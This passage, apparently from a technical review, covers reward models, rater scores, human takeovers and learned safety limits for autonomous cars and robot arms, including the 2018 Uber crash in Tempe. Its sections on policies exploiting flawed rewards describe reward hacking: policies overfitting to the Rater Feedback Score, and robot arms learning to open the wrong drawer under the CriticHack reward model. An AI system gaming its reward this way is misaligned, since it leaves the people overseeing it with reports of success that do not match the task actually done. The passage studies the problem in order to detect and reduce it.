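The DPO loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the rejected path to the preferred one, relative to the starting policy. DPO is simpler to run, but *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes preference tuning on its own as prone to unstable training and drift, and therefore adds a direct score for every candidate path.

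### Rare situations and extreme harms

If a situation occurs in 0.03 per cent of cases, 100,000 random comparisons will contain about 30 examples of it. A reward model that got all 30 wrong could still agree with the raters 99.97 per cent of the time. For a one-in-a-million situation, the sample has a 90 per cent chance of containing no examples.

Deliberately collecting comparisons of dangerous scenes helps when such scenes are rare in the data, but it doesn't help a reward model learn how severe each danger is. If raters prefer A to B 99 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model sets A's reward ln 99, or about 4.6, above B's. Suppose they prefer a smooth ride to a jolt, and a jolt to a death, each 99 per cent of the time. If the smooth ride's reward is zero, the jolt gets −4.6 and the death −9.2. A policy that maximises expected reward would then treat a certain jolt as equal to a 50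 per cent chance of a smooth ride and a 50 per cent chance of a death.

No rater would accept that trade, but nobody asked them about it. They would presumably prefer the jolt to the death every time, and unanimous choices set no upper limit on the gap between their scores. The learned gap then depends on how long training runs and how strongly it discourages large values. To measure a gap of even 9.2, engineers would need tens of thousands of comparisons, because a gap that size corresponds to one dissenting choice in 10,000. Engineers using a method called Safe RLHF instead ask raters about harm separately and train a cost function on the answers.

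### Waymo's ratings of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments showing rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control, furniture in the road or a flock of birds. In one test of their search method, the researchers started with 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic rules and a language model kept 0.1 per cent of those miles, and human reviewers kept about a third of that. The dataset's figure of "less than 0.03%" comes from this test and is a share of miles driven, so each particular hazard is rarer than the figure suggests.

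For each rated segment, a labeller finds the moment when the critical event becomes visible. A motion-prediction model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows them to about a dozen varied ones, and the labeller picks three, including at least one that shows good driving. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when a path has several faults. Under the basic deductions, a path loses as many points for a safety violation as for needless braking and hesitation together, so this scale also compresses differences in severity.

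The Rater Feedback Score compares a policy's planned path with the three rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. For each rated path with score s, the policy earns

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise errors, each divided by its tolerance. At speeds above 11 metres a second, the tolerances at 3 seconds are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. At 5 seconds they are 1.8 and 7.2 metres, and at walking pace all of them halve. The policy keeps its best result at each time, the two results are averaged, and anything below 4 becomes 4. For example, a fast-moving car that is 1.5 metres to the side of a 10-point path at 3 seconds earns 3.2 there. If it is back within tolerance at 5 seconds, it earns 10, for a final score of 6.6.

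Within the tolerances, a path can run a metre closer to a cyclist than the rated path without losing a point. The floor of 4 limits how far one disaster can lower a policy's average. A policy that scores 8.2 on 99 scenes and drives into a pedestrian on the hundredth averages at least 8.158, more than the average of a policy that scores 8.1 on all hundred.

Differences of that size now separate the leading methods. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) report 8.135 on the hidden test set, compared with 8.079 for the next best published method. They left an existing driving model unchanged and trained a small controller that adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its path. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 8.211, but on 100 validation sequences they held out themselves.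 They also report that the driving recorded in the validation scenes scores 8.13. The best systems thus score about as well as the recorded drives, though on different scenes.

These are open-loop scores, based on recorded images, so they don't show what would happen if the car carried out its plan. Yang and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction or recovery, and should count only as supporting evidence. Seo and Joa's simulator experiments show that these scores can mislead. Removing the model's written reasoning brought its plans 3.3 per cent closer to the recorded drives, but when the model drove 300 simulated scenes without it, at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21. Seo and Joa's controller did better on both tests, with 7 at-fault collisions, or about one in every 43 ten-second drives.

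### The crash rates that hand-written rewards accept

Writing the reward by hand removes the need for raters, but the reward must still reflect how severe each danger is. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and devised eight sanity checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

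| Check | What goes wrong | Finding or example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | Points go to a way of driving rather than to outcomes | At least 13 of 19 papers; one penalised all lane changes, even those away from a pedestrian |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards ranked crashing halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Completed trips outweigh too many crashes | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
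| Loopholes | Bad behaviour earns points | A car circles to collect points for progress again and again |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters | No term for passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms cover the same harm | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until one algorithm drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
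| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The risk check works by finding a point of indifference. Let p be the probability of completing the trip at which the reward rates setting out and staying parked equally:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward. Say that a reward gives 100 points for a completed 10-kilometre trip, −900 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. Then p is 0.9, or nine completed trips for every crash. Counting the 5 kilometres before the crash, the reward accepts one collision every 95 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres per collision, the crash penalty would have to be about ten million points.

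Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards that allowed this calculation with rough estimates of human crash rates. Even under the most cautious reward, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These were research systems, and one was for a racing video game, so the result doesn't describe cars on the road. But it shows that a penalty can be far too small even when it looks large next to the other terms.

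Designers have a reason to keep the collision penalty small, since a policy can avoid collisions by staying still. *DriveMind* (2025) tested a reward of −1 for a collision and nothing else, and the resulting policies hardly moved. Knox and colleagues argue that engineers can start from a policy that already drives well, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its true value during training. Waymo's BC-SAC relied on demonstrations to encourage movement. The true value of the penalty is still an open question. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that no standard, including ISO 26262, defines safety in a way that designers could turn into a reward.

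Learned rewards are even harder to judge, since there is no apparent way to check one without already knowing the right answer. Knox and colleagues consider it unacceptable to trust them blindly where safety is at stake. Their checks still apply to learned rewards, however. For example, an engineer can use any reward model to score a parked car and a crash, and see which scores higher.

### Raters or rules

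Yang and colleagues divide the methods for refining a driving policy after imitation into four families. Distillation copies a stronger teacher, preference-based alignment learns from preference pairs, reinforcement learning uses scores, and test-time refinement picks the best of several paths while the car is driving. *DriveDPO* is in the preference family, although its pairs come from simulator rules. TrajHF, whose name includes "human feedback", trains by reinforcement learning.

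Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed TrajHF to match driving styles. Staff at the carmaker Li Auto had sorted takeovers into classes such as "too conservative", and the team used these to find situations where style matters. This produced 4,489 clips of "aggressive" human driving. The reward measures how close the policy's path comes to the recorded aggressive one. People's preferences therefore enter through the choice of clips, and the method does not use a Bradley–Terry model of which path is better.

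Five annotators then judged paths from the tuned and original policies in 199 scenes, without knowing which was which. The tuned policy was meant to be more aggressive, and they rated it at least as aggressive as the original in 75 per cent of cases. Ties count in its favour, so an unchanged policy would have scored 100 per cent, and the figure doesn't show how often the tuned policy was rated more aggressive. In one example, the original policy stayed behind pedestrians or cyclists, while the tuned policy used the opposite lane to pass them.

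TrajHF's main result is a score of 94.0 on NAVSIM, the benchmark that simulates four-second plans. But the version that earned this score was trained without Li Auto's data and picked the best of 100 candidate paths. The score is therefore evidence for the network design and the selection step, not for the safety of preference tuning. Li and colleagues did not report collision rates for the tuned policy.

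DriveDPO uses NAVSIM's rules as the judge. The simulator scores each path as

no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

Because the safety terms multiply the rest, a path that scores zero for collisions scores zero overall, however much progress it makes. The policy first learns from a blend of this score and closeness to the human path. It then samples 1,024 paths per scene. The best path becomes the winner, and the loser is the path closest to the human's among those scoring below 0.3. From these pairs, the policy can learn where a path that looks human becomes dangerous, which random comparisons would rarely show.

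| Training signal | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Training on rules alone gave the most progress and the worst collision score. *DriveDPO* attributes this to aggressive driving by a policy with no human example to follow. Choosing the pairs carefully also mattered, because simply pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring paths gave 89.3. On Bench2Drive, where simulated traffic reacts to the car, the full method completed only 31 per cent of routes successfully.

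Replacing raters with rules makes labels cheap and consistent, and lets engineers generate as many dangerous examples as they like. But the labels cover only dangers that the rules describe and the simulator can represent. Xu and colleagues point out that NAVSIM's score needs the positions and movements of every road user, which is impractical for a flock of birds. The score also penalises leaving the road, even when that is the right way to avoid a crash. Human raters can handle both cases, though slowly and on a crude scale. Combining the two approaches seems sensible, and there is some evidence for it. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a model to predict NAVSIM's score and found that the real rules were a better training signal than the model's predictions, but that adding the model's other judgements to the rules improved the results.

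### Policies that exploit a flawed reward

Tuning a policy to raise its reward can also teach it to exploit the reward's flaws. Lu, Huang and colleagues identified two ways a policy can do this when trained on the Rater Feedback Score. The score checks the path at only two moments, so the path can wander between them. It also keeps only the best of three matches with rated paths, so the policy can overfit to whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. They therefore trained on a modified score that checks the path every second and takes a weighted average over the rated paths.

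Their tests of other systems show that gains can be much smaller on scenes a policy didn't train on. One policy, Curious-VLA, improved from 5.83 to 7.16 over all the rated scenes, about three-quarters of which it had trained on, but only from 5.81 to 5.95 on the held-out scenes. Yang and colleagues warn of a similar problem with rewards that combine several terms, where a policy can raise the total by improving an easy term while safety stays the same or gets worse. They recommend reporting each term separately.

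The evidence is clearer for robot arms, because researchers can check whether the arm did the task. Many arms now train on rewards from models that score their success from video. *RoboReward* (2026) found that one such model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave full marks to an arm that was meant to place a toy on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The model gave 2 out of 5 to an arm that had opened a drawer correctly. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the arm never completed the task.

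A failure that total is easy to notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied one that isn't. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent. But the arm also opened the wrong drawer instead 10.9 points more often, up from 14.1 per cent. When they trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The pattern carried over to a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition:

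| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, that fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. The overall figure was much higher because most failures were obvious ones in which the arm achieved almost nothing.

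The exponential formula for the tuned policy explains the result. Tuning makes a behaviour more common if it earns a higher reward than the behaviours it can replace, even if a correct attempt would earn as much or more. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above fumbling, so openings of both the right and wrong drawers became more common. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before any training, which of three arrangements of blocks would lead the arm to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

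They also nearly eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures, both in simulation and on the physical arm, by editing the video before scoring each attempt. They redrew it with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. The same method would be dangerous for a self-driving car. If the car knocked down a pedestrian, the redrawn video would show the pedestrian back on the pavement, and the score wouldn't reflect the collision.

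## Learning from human takeovers and corrections

The starting point for learning from takeovers is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the classic remedy for compounding errors.

### DAgger and its guarantee

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
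2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

DAgger was tested on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. More laps by the human expert didn't help a cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no example of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert's labels for those moments taught later policies how to get out.

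Plain imitation can cost up to e × T² over T steps. DAgger's bound on the extra cost, leaving out a constant, is

u × T × e

where e is now the error rate in situations that the policies themselves reached. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles every step after it. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, as in the earlier example, u = 3 gives 0.3 bad steps instead of 10. But if nobody can undo the mistake, u can be as large as 100, and the bound returns to 10. A car that has drifted half a metre has a small u, while one that has hit a child has the largest possible. The guarantee therefore improves least for the errors that matter most to safety.

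The bound also assumes that the expert can label every situation the policy reaches, and that some policy of the chosen type can match those labels closely. The learning algorithm must be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Even when these assumptions hold, the result limits an average cost, so it is not a hard constraint.

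### Handing control to the expert

Step 2 of DAgger puts a half-trained policy in control. The game returns the kart to the track when it falls off, but a real car's crash into pedestrians can't be undone. Ross and colleagues let the expert control a random share of the steps, which makes the early rounds less erratic but creates another problem. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. If a driver's steering takes effect only some of the time, the wheel seems to lag and the driver may overcorrect, and if it never takes effect, the driver gets no feedback while labelling. Either way, the labels get worse and the car may become unstable.

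Zhang and Cho automated the handover to the expert in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016). Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict from the camera image whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than about 5 per cent of full lock. If so, the expert drives, and the method adds only those moments to the training data. In a racing simulator, a policy trained only on recordings drove every test lap without trouble when the expert took over in this way. The expert drove 7 per cent of the time on empty tracks and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy no longer needed the expert.

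However, that expert was a program that knew the position of every nearby car and could take over instantly. The second network learned to predict disagreements about steering but not braking, so it might not have triggered a handover if the policy failed to brake for a child on a straight road.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person takes over when they judge the situation unsafe, keeps full control until it is safe again, and presses a button to hand control back. The method adds only the human's recovery driving to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. The resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The tests covered only about a kilometre per method, and they treat the results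 as a reason for further trials. They also rule the method out wherever the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

Takeovers can also show where a policy is unreliable. HG-DAgger trains several networks and records how much they disagree whenever the human steps in. It computes a threshold for this disagreement from the later takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. A machine could use such a signal to ask for help, so the human wouldn't have to watch constantly. But *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that uncertainty estimates often don't match the moments when people would step in, and instead trains the machine to imitate people's decisions to intervene.

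### What a takeover reveals

A human correction is a demonstration, but often a mediocre one. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Their corrections scored lower than both ordinary human demonstrations and the actions of a fully trained policy. Some also followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

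A takeover is evidence that the robot made a mistake in the preceding seconds, but it doesn't show which action was wrong. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor waits until just before the crash to take over, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) reports a similar effect on real robot arms. Policies trained on corrections made after an error made many more unnecessary recovery movements than policies trained on corrections made before one.

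Zhu and colleagues deal with late takeovers by asking supervisors afterwards how late they intervened. They then train a cost function using the Bradley–Terry formula, treating a stretch of driving that led to a takeover as worse than one that did not. They make this comparison only if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to a takeover as during the other. In simulated driving, the resulting policies crashed less often than policies trained without allowing for the delay.

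If a person doesn't intervene, that is only weak evidence that they approve of what the machine is doing. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, the quality of the robot's immediate action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. They intervened when progress had stalled for a while. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) likewise found that novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. A machine that moves quickly towards its goal but passes too close to somebody gives no such sign. But people may watch for danger more carefully on a road than in a simulated task where nobody can get hurt.

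### HACO and predicted preferences

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, developed a method called HACO that uses these signals separately and needs no reward from the simulator. It trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

Q scores action a in situation s. Training raises this score for the human's correction and lowers it for the action that the human overrode. H measures the variety of the policy's actions and keeps the policy trying different ones where the human allows it. Q_int predicts the penalty for future takeovers. The penalty applies only at the first step of each takeover and is larger the more the machine's action differed in direction from the human's.

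Without a penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight for the edge of the road, because the human would take over there and supply high-scoring actions. But when every takeover carried the same penalty, the car learned not to move at all. Li and colleagues blame mistimed takeovers. If the human reacts late, the penalty may fall on the action that was getting the car out of danger.

The table compares HACO to a human, HG-DAgger, and soft actor-critic (SAC) with a collision penalty. SAC is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in Waymo's BC-SAC. All the tests took place in a simulator.

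| Driver | Training steps | Violations in training | Success on new roads | Violations per test drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | – | – | 98% | 0.16 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |

HACO had about 1 per cent as many violations (collisions with vehicles or obstacles) in training as SAC, mostly because it needed far fewer training steps. Its violation rate per step was about a third of SAC's. Human supervision made training safer but did not make the finished driver safer, as HACO driving alone had about as many collisions per drive as SAC and five times as many as the human. It also drove timidly, because people usually slow the car down when they take over to prevent a collision.

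The human drove 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, in a session of about 50 minutes. Cai and colleagues reduced this effort by showing the supervisor where the car would be over the next second if it kept its current action. When the supervisor takes over, their method assumes that the same correction is also right in the next few predicted situations, and adds a preference pair for each. One takeover produces several training examples, including some from dangerous states that the car never entered. Four predicted steps worked best. Using fewer left some risky states out of the data, while using more applied the correction to situations it no longer fitted.

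After 10,000 steps with a real human supervisor, the policy reached its destination in 76 per cent of test drives, and the human had driven 29 per cent of the steps. HACO reached its destination in 11 per cent of drives, and the human had driven 63 per cent of the steps. In the earlier study, HACO reached 83 per cent after three times as many steps, so the comparison shows faster learning rather than better final performance. One version of the preview assumed that all other traffic stood still. It worked almost as well in the simulator, but it would not show a child about to step out from behind a van.

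### Corrections on real robots

In *π\*0.6*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested corrections on longer physical tasks (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by an operator who takes control remotely. People mark each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learns to predict how much longer the task will take, and training uses its predictions to tag each action as better or worse than a set standard. Human corrections always get the "better" tag. In operation, the robot runs with the tag set to "better".

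| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Success after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Over 90% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Below 90% |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Over 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About 90% for folding and labelling |

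On varied laundry and espresso, the failure rate fell by about half and successes per hour more than doubled, compared with the same model before it practised on the robot. The corrections and the robot's own practice went into training together, so these gains don't show how much the corrections contributed. On T-shirts and shorts, practice alone increased successes per hour by 50 per cent. In a separate test, after two rounds of training, the robot succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts to fold a shirt with its collar facing up. The main text describes this as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it.

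Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to perfect its behaviour, because taking over is disruptive and even skilled operators are inconsistent. In the T-shirt task, operators found it hard to correct the robot at all once its speed approached theirs.

A 90 per cent success rate is useful for making coffee, and the robot once ran for 13 hours. But a robot making one attempt every 200 seconds would fail almost twice an hour at that rate. Most failures in box assembly were harmless timeouts. The study doesn't report how often the robot did something dangerous, so its results can't be compared with the failure rates that machinery standards set for safety functions.

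Newer systems learn while they work. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) reports about 90 per cent success across five tasks after two hours of training, with fewer interventions than HG-DAgger. Fewer interventions can mean that the robot improved or that the supervisor was less watchful. *Training in Deployment* (2026) also reports a decline in interventions, but its evidence is stronger because it shows that the robot improved when nobody took over.

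### Reaction time and attention

At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), a car travels 30 metres during a two-second takeover. It then needs another 16 metres to stop, braking hard on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared. If a child steps out 40 metres ahead, the supervisor has 10 metres left for braking, and the car hits the child at about 33 kilometres an hour. A car that braked at once would stop with 24 metres to spare.

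Two seconds is a fairly quick takeover. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for people holding a phone or tablet. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton reported that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds when nothing was urgent. Most such experiments measure the time from when the car asks the driver to take over. But a policy that misjudges a child may give no warning, so the supervisor must first notice the error.

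Errors are harder to notice when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Supervising a self-driving car is a different task, but there too almost every check finds nothing.

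Drivers can also fail to take over while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid. Although the drivers knew they were responsible, 21 of them hit it while looking straight at it. Many had expected the car to react.

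Zhu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when people supervised their simulated cars. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Late takeovers therefore make training less safe and also give the machine worse examples to learn from.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and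 discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to withhold hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms and give the operator time to act. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, began to steer just before the car struck Herzberg and braked afterwards.

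The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the design relied on the operator during a second when no operator could have helped. The board also faulted Uber for weak oversight of its operators and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

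### Which hazards takeovers can cover

Learning from takeovers works best for errors that are common, visible and slow to cause harm. A supervisor can correct a car that drifts in its lane, or a robot arm that fumbles a box, hundreds of times without anyone getting hurt. But if a dangerous situation arises once in a million kilometres, collecting 100 corrections takes about 100 million supervised kilometres. Each time, the supervisor has to react correctly after a long stretch when nothing happened.

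Engineers can stage rare scenes in a simulator and pause them while an expert works out the right response. This removes the danger and the time pressure, but engineers have to think of each scene first, and an expert who isn't driving may choose differently from one who is.

Some hazards develop too fast for any supervisor to prevent. If a supervisor needs two seconds to take over a factory arm moving at one metre per second, the arm travels two metres in that time, enough to hit a worker standing beside it. When a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the car reaches the child in 1.3 seconds. Even an attentive supervisor may not have touched the brake by then, but the car could stop within 16 metres if it braked automatically and immediately.

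## Learning safety limits from people and training within them

A supervisor cannot brake in time for a child who steps out 20 metres ahead, so the machine needs safety limits of its own. Engineers can write some of these down, such as a top speed for a robot arm, but others depend on circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a motorway, where the safe gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. Researchers have therefore tried to infer limits from what people do or how they judge behaviour, and then to train policies that stay within them.

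### Inferring a limit from a detour

If an expert passes up a shorter or better-rewarded path, something probably forbids it. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* turns this idea into an algorithm that, unlike plain imitation, looks for a limit that also holds in other tasks. For example, a car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is heading (*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, 2018).

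Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between a policy and a cost function. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of f over a run when policy π is in control, and let π_E be the expert's policy. The reward r for the task is known, and the cost function c starts as a guess. The algorithm repeats two steps:

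1. Find the policy π with the highest reward J(π, r) among those that cost no more than the expert, J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c).
2. Choose a new c that makes J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) as large as possible, averaged over the policies found so far. This puts high costs where the learner goes and the expert doesn't.

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a workshop floor of 12 squares from S to G in as few moves as possible. Dots mark the expert's route.

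| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | • | • | • |
| Row 2 | S | | G |
| Row 3 | | | |
| Row 4 | | | |

The expert takes four moves, although the straight line takes two. In the first round the learner has no limits, so it takes the straight line through the middle square of row 2. The expert never entered that square, so the algorithm marks it as forbidden. The shortest remaining routes take four moves, along row 1 or row 3. If the learner picks row 1, it matches the expert and the algorithm can stop. If it picks row 3, the algorithm may forbid those squares too, although the expert had no reason to prefer either route.

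### Why the answer is not unique

If the expert wanted the shortest permitted route, the demonstration shows that five squares are safe and that the middle square of row 2 is forbidden. Each of the other six squares could be forbidden or free without changing the expert's choice, so 2⁶ = 64 different sets of forbidden squares explain the same demonstration. The expert may have avoided row 3 because it is full of holes, or only because it is no shorter than row 1. Going through row 4 would make the trip longer, so the expert would avoid it whether or not it was safe.

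The algorithm needs a rule for choosing among the 64. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) write in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that the usual aim is to find the smallest set of limits that explains the demonstrations. In the workshop, an algorithm following that rule would treat rows 3 and 4 as safe, which is dangerous if row 4 contains an open pit. Kim and colleagues note that earlier methods often do the opposite and forbid everything the expert didn't do. The robot could then travel only along row 1 and would be useless for most other errands.

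The inference also depends on knowing what the expert wanted. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of goals and limits can produce the same behaviour, which is why most methods assume the reward is known. If the expert took row 1 to pass the coffee machine, the algorithm would infer a limit that doesn't exist. The inference also requires the expert to obey the limit. From drivers who habitually exceed the speed limit by 10 per cent, the algorithm would learn a limit 10 per cent too high.

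### Demonstrations from several tasks

Demonstrations of other tasks can reduce the number of possible explanations. If a second expert crosses straight along row 3, those three squares must be free, and only 2³ = 8 explanations remain. If a third then crosses along row 4, only one remains.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A network trained on demonstrations of one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks together roughly recovered the maze. However, the demonstrations came from policies trained with knowledge of the true walls, and people are less consistent.

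Recovering a limit exactly takes far more data. If costs can take any value, Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs. With four possible moves per square, that is 48 policies for the workshop floor, and no dataset could meet this condition for a car. They also prove a weaker guarantee, that a policy trained on enough tasks is nearly as safe as the expert on average over new tasks of the same kind. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks, and the robot can still be unsafe in a rare task even when the average meets the guarantee.

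Demonstrating more tasks helps mainly by showing that more states are safe. No task requires driving fast towards a child, so experts never demonstrate the states nearest to an accident, however many tasks they perform.

### Limits that depend on the machine

Even a perfect algorithm with plentiful data would infer a stricter limit than the one the expert had in mind. A car at 15 metres per second needs 16 metres to stop, so a careful driver is never 10 metres from a wall ahead at that speed. The algorithm therefore forbids that state, even though the car hasn't hit anything. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that an ideal version of the method recovers all the states from which a crash is inevitable, not just the crashes themselves. The proof assumes that the demonstrations reach every state from which a crash is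 still avoidable. Real drivers leave a margin, so the forbidden region inferred from their driving would normally be larger still.

This is useful for predicting when it will be too late to stop. But the region depends on the vehicle. A loaded lorry that brakes half as hard as the car needs 32 metres to stop. If engineers used the car's limit to check the lorry's current state, a lorry 20 metres from the wall would pass even though it could no longer avoid a crash. A planner can prevent this by looking ahead using the lorry's actual braking ability. Qadri and colleagues assume such planning in the transfers they analyse, where the worst result is needless caution. Limits learned on a sluggish machine likewise make an agile one too cautious.

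### Tests with human and automatic experts

Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks from people who controlled the robots by keyboard. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate the likelihood that a state came from the demonstrations, rather than trying to recover the limit itself. In familiar states the policy receives the task's normal reward, and in unfamiliar ones it receives a penalty that grows as familiarity falls. SafeQIL also discourages the policy from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above a similar demonstrated one, to keep it from favoring shortcuts through unfamiliar states.

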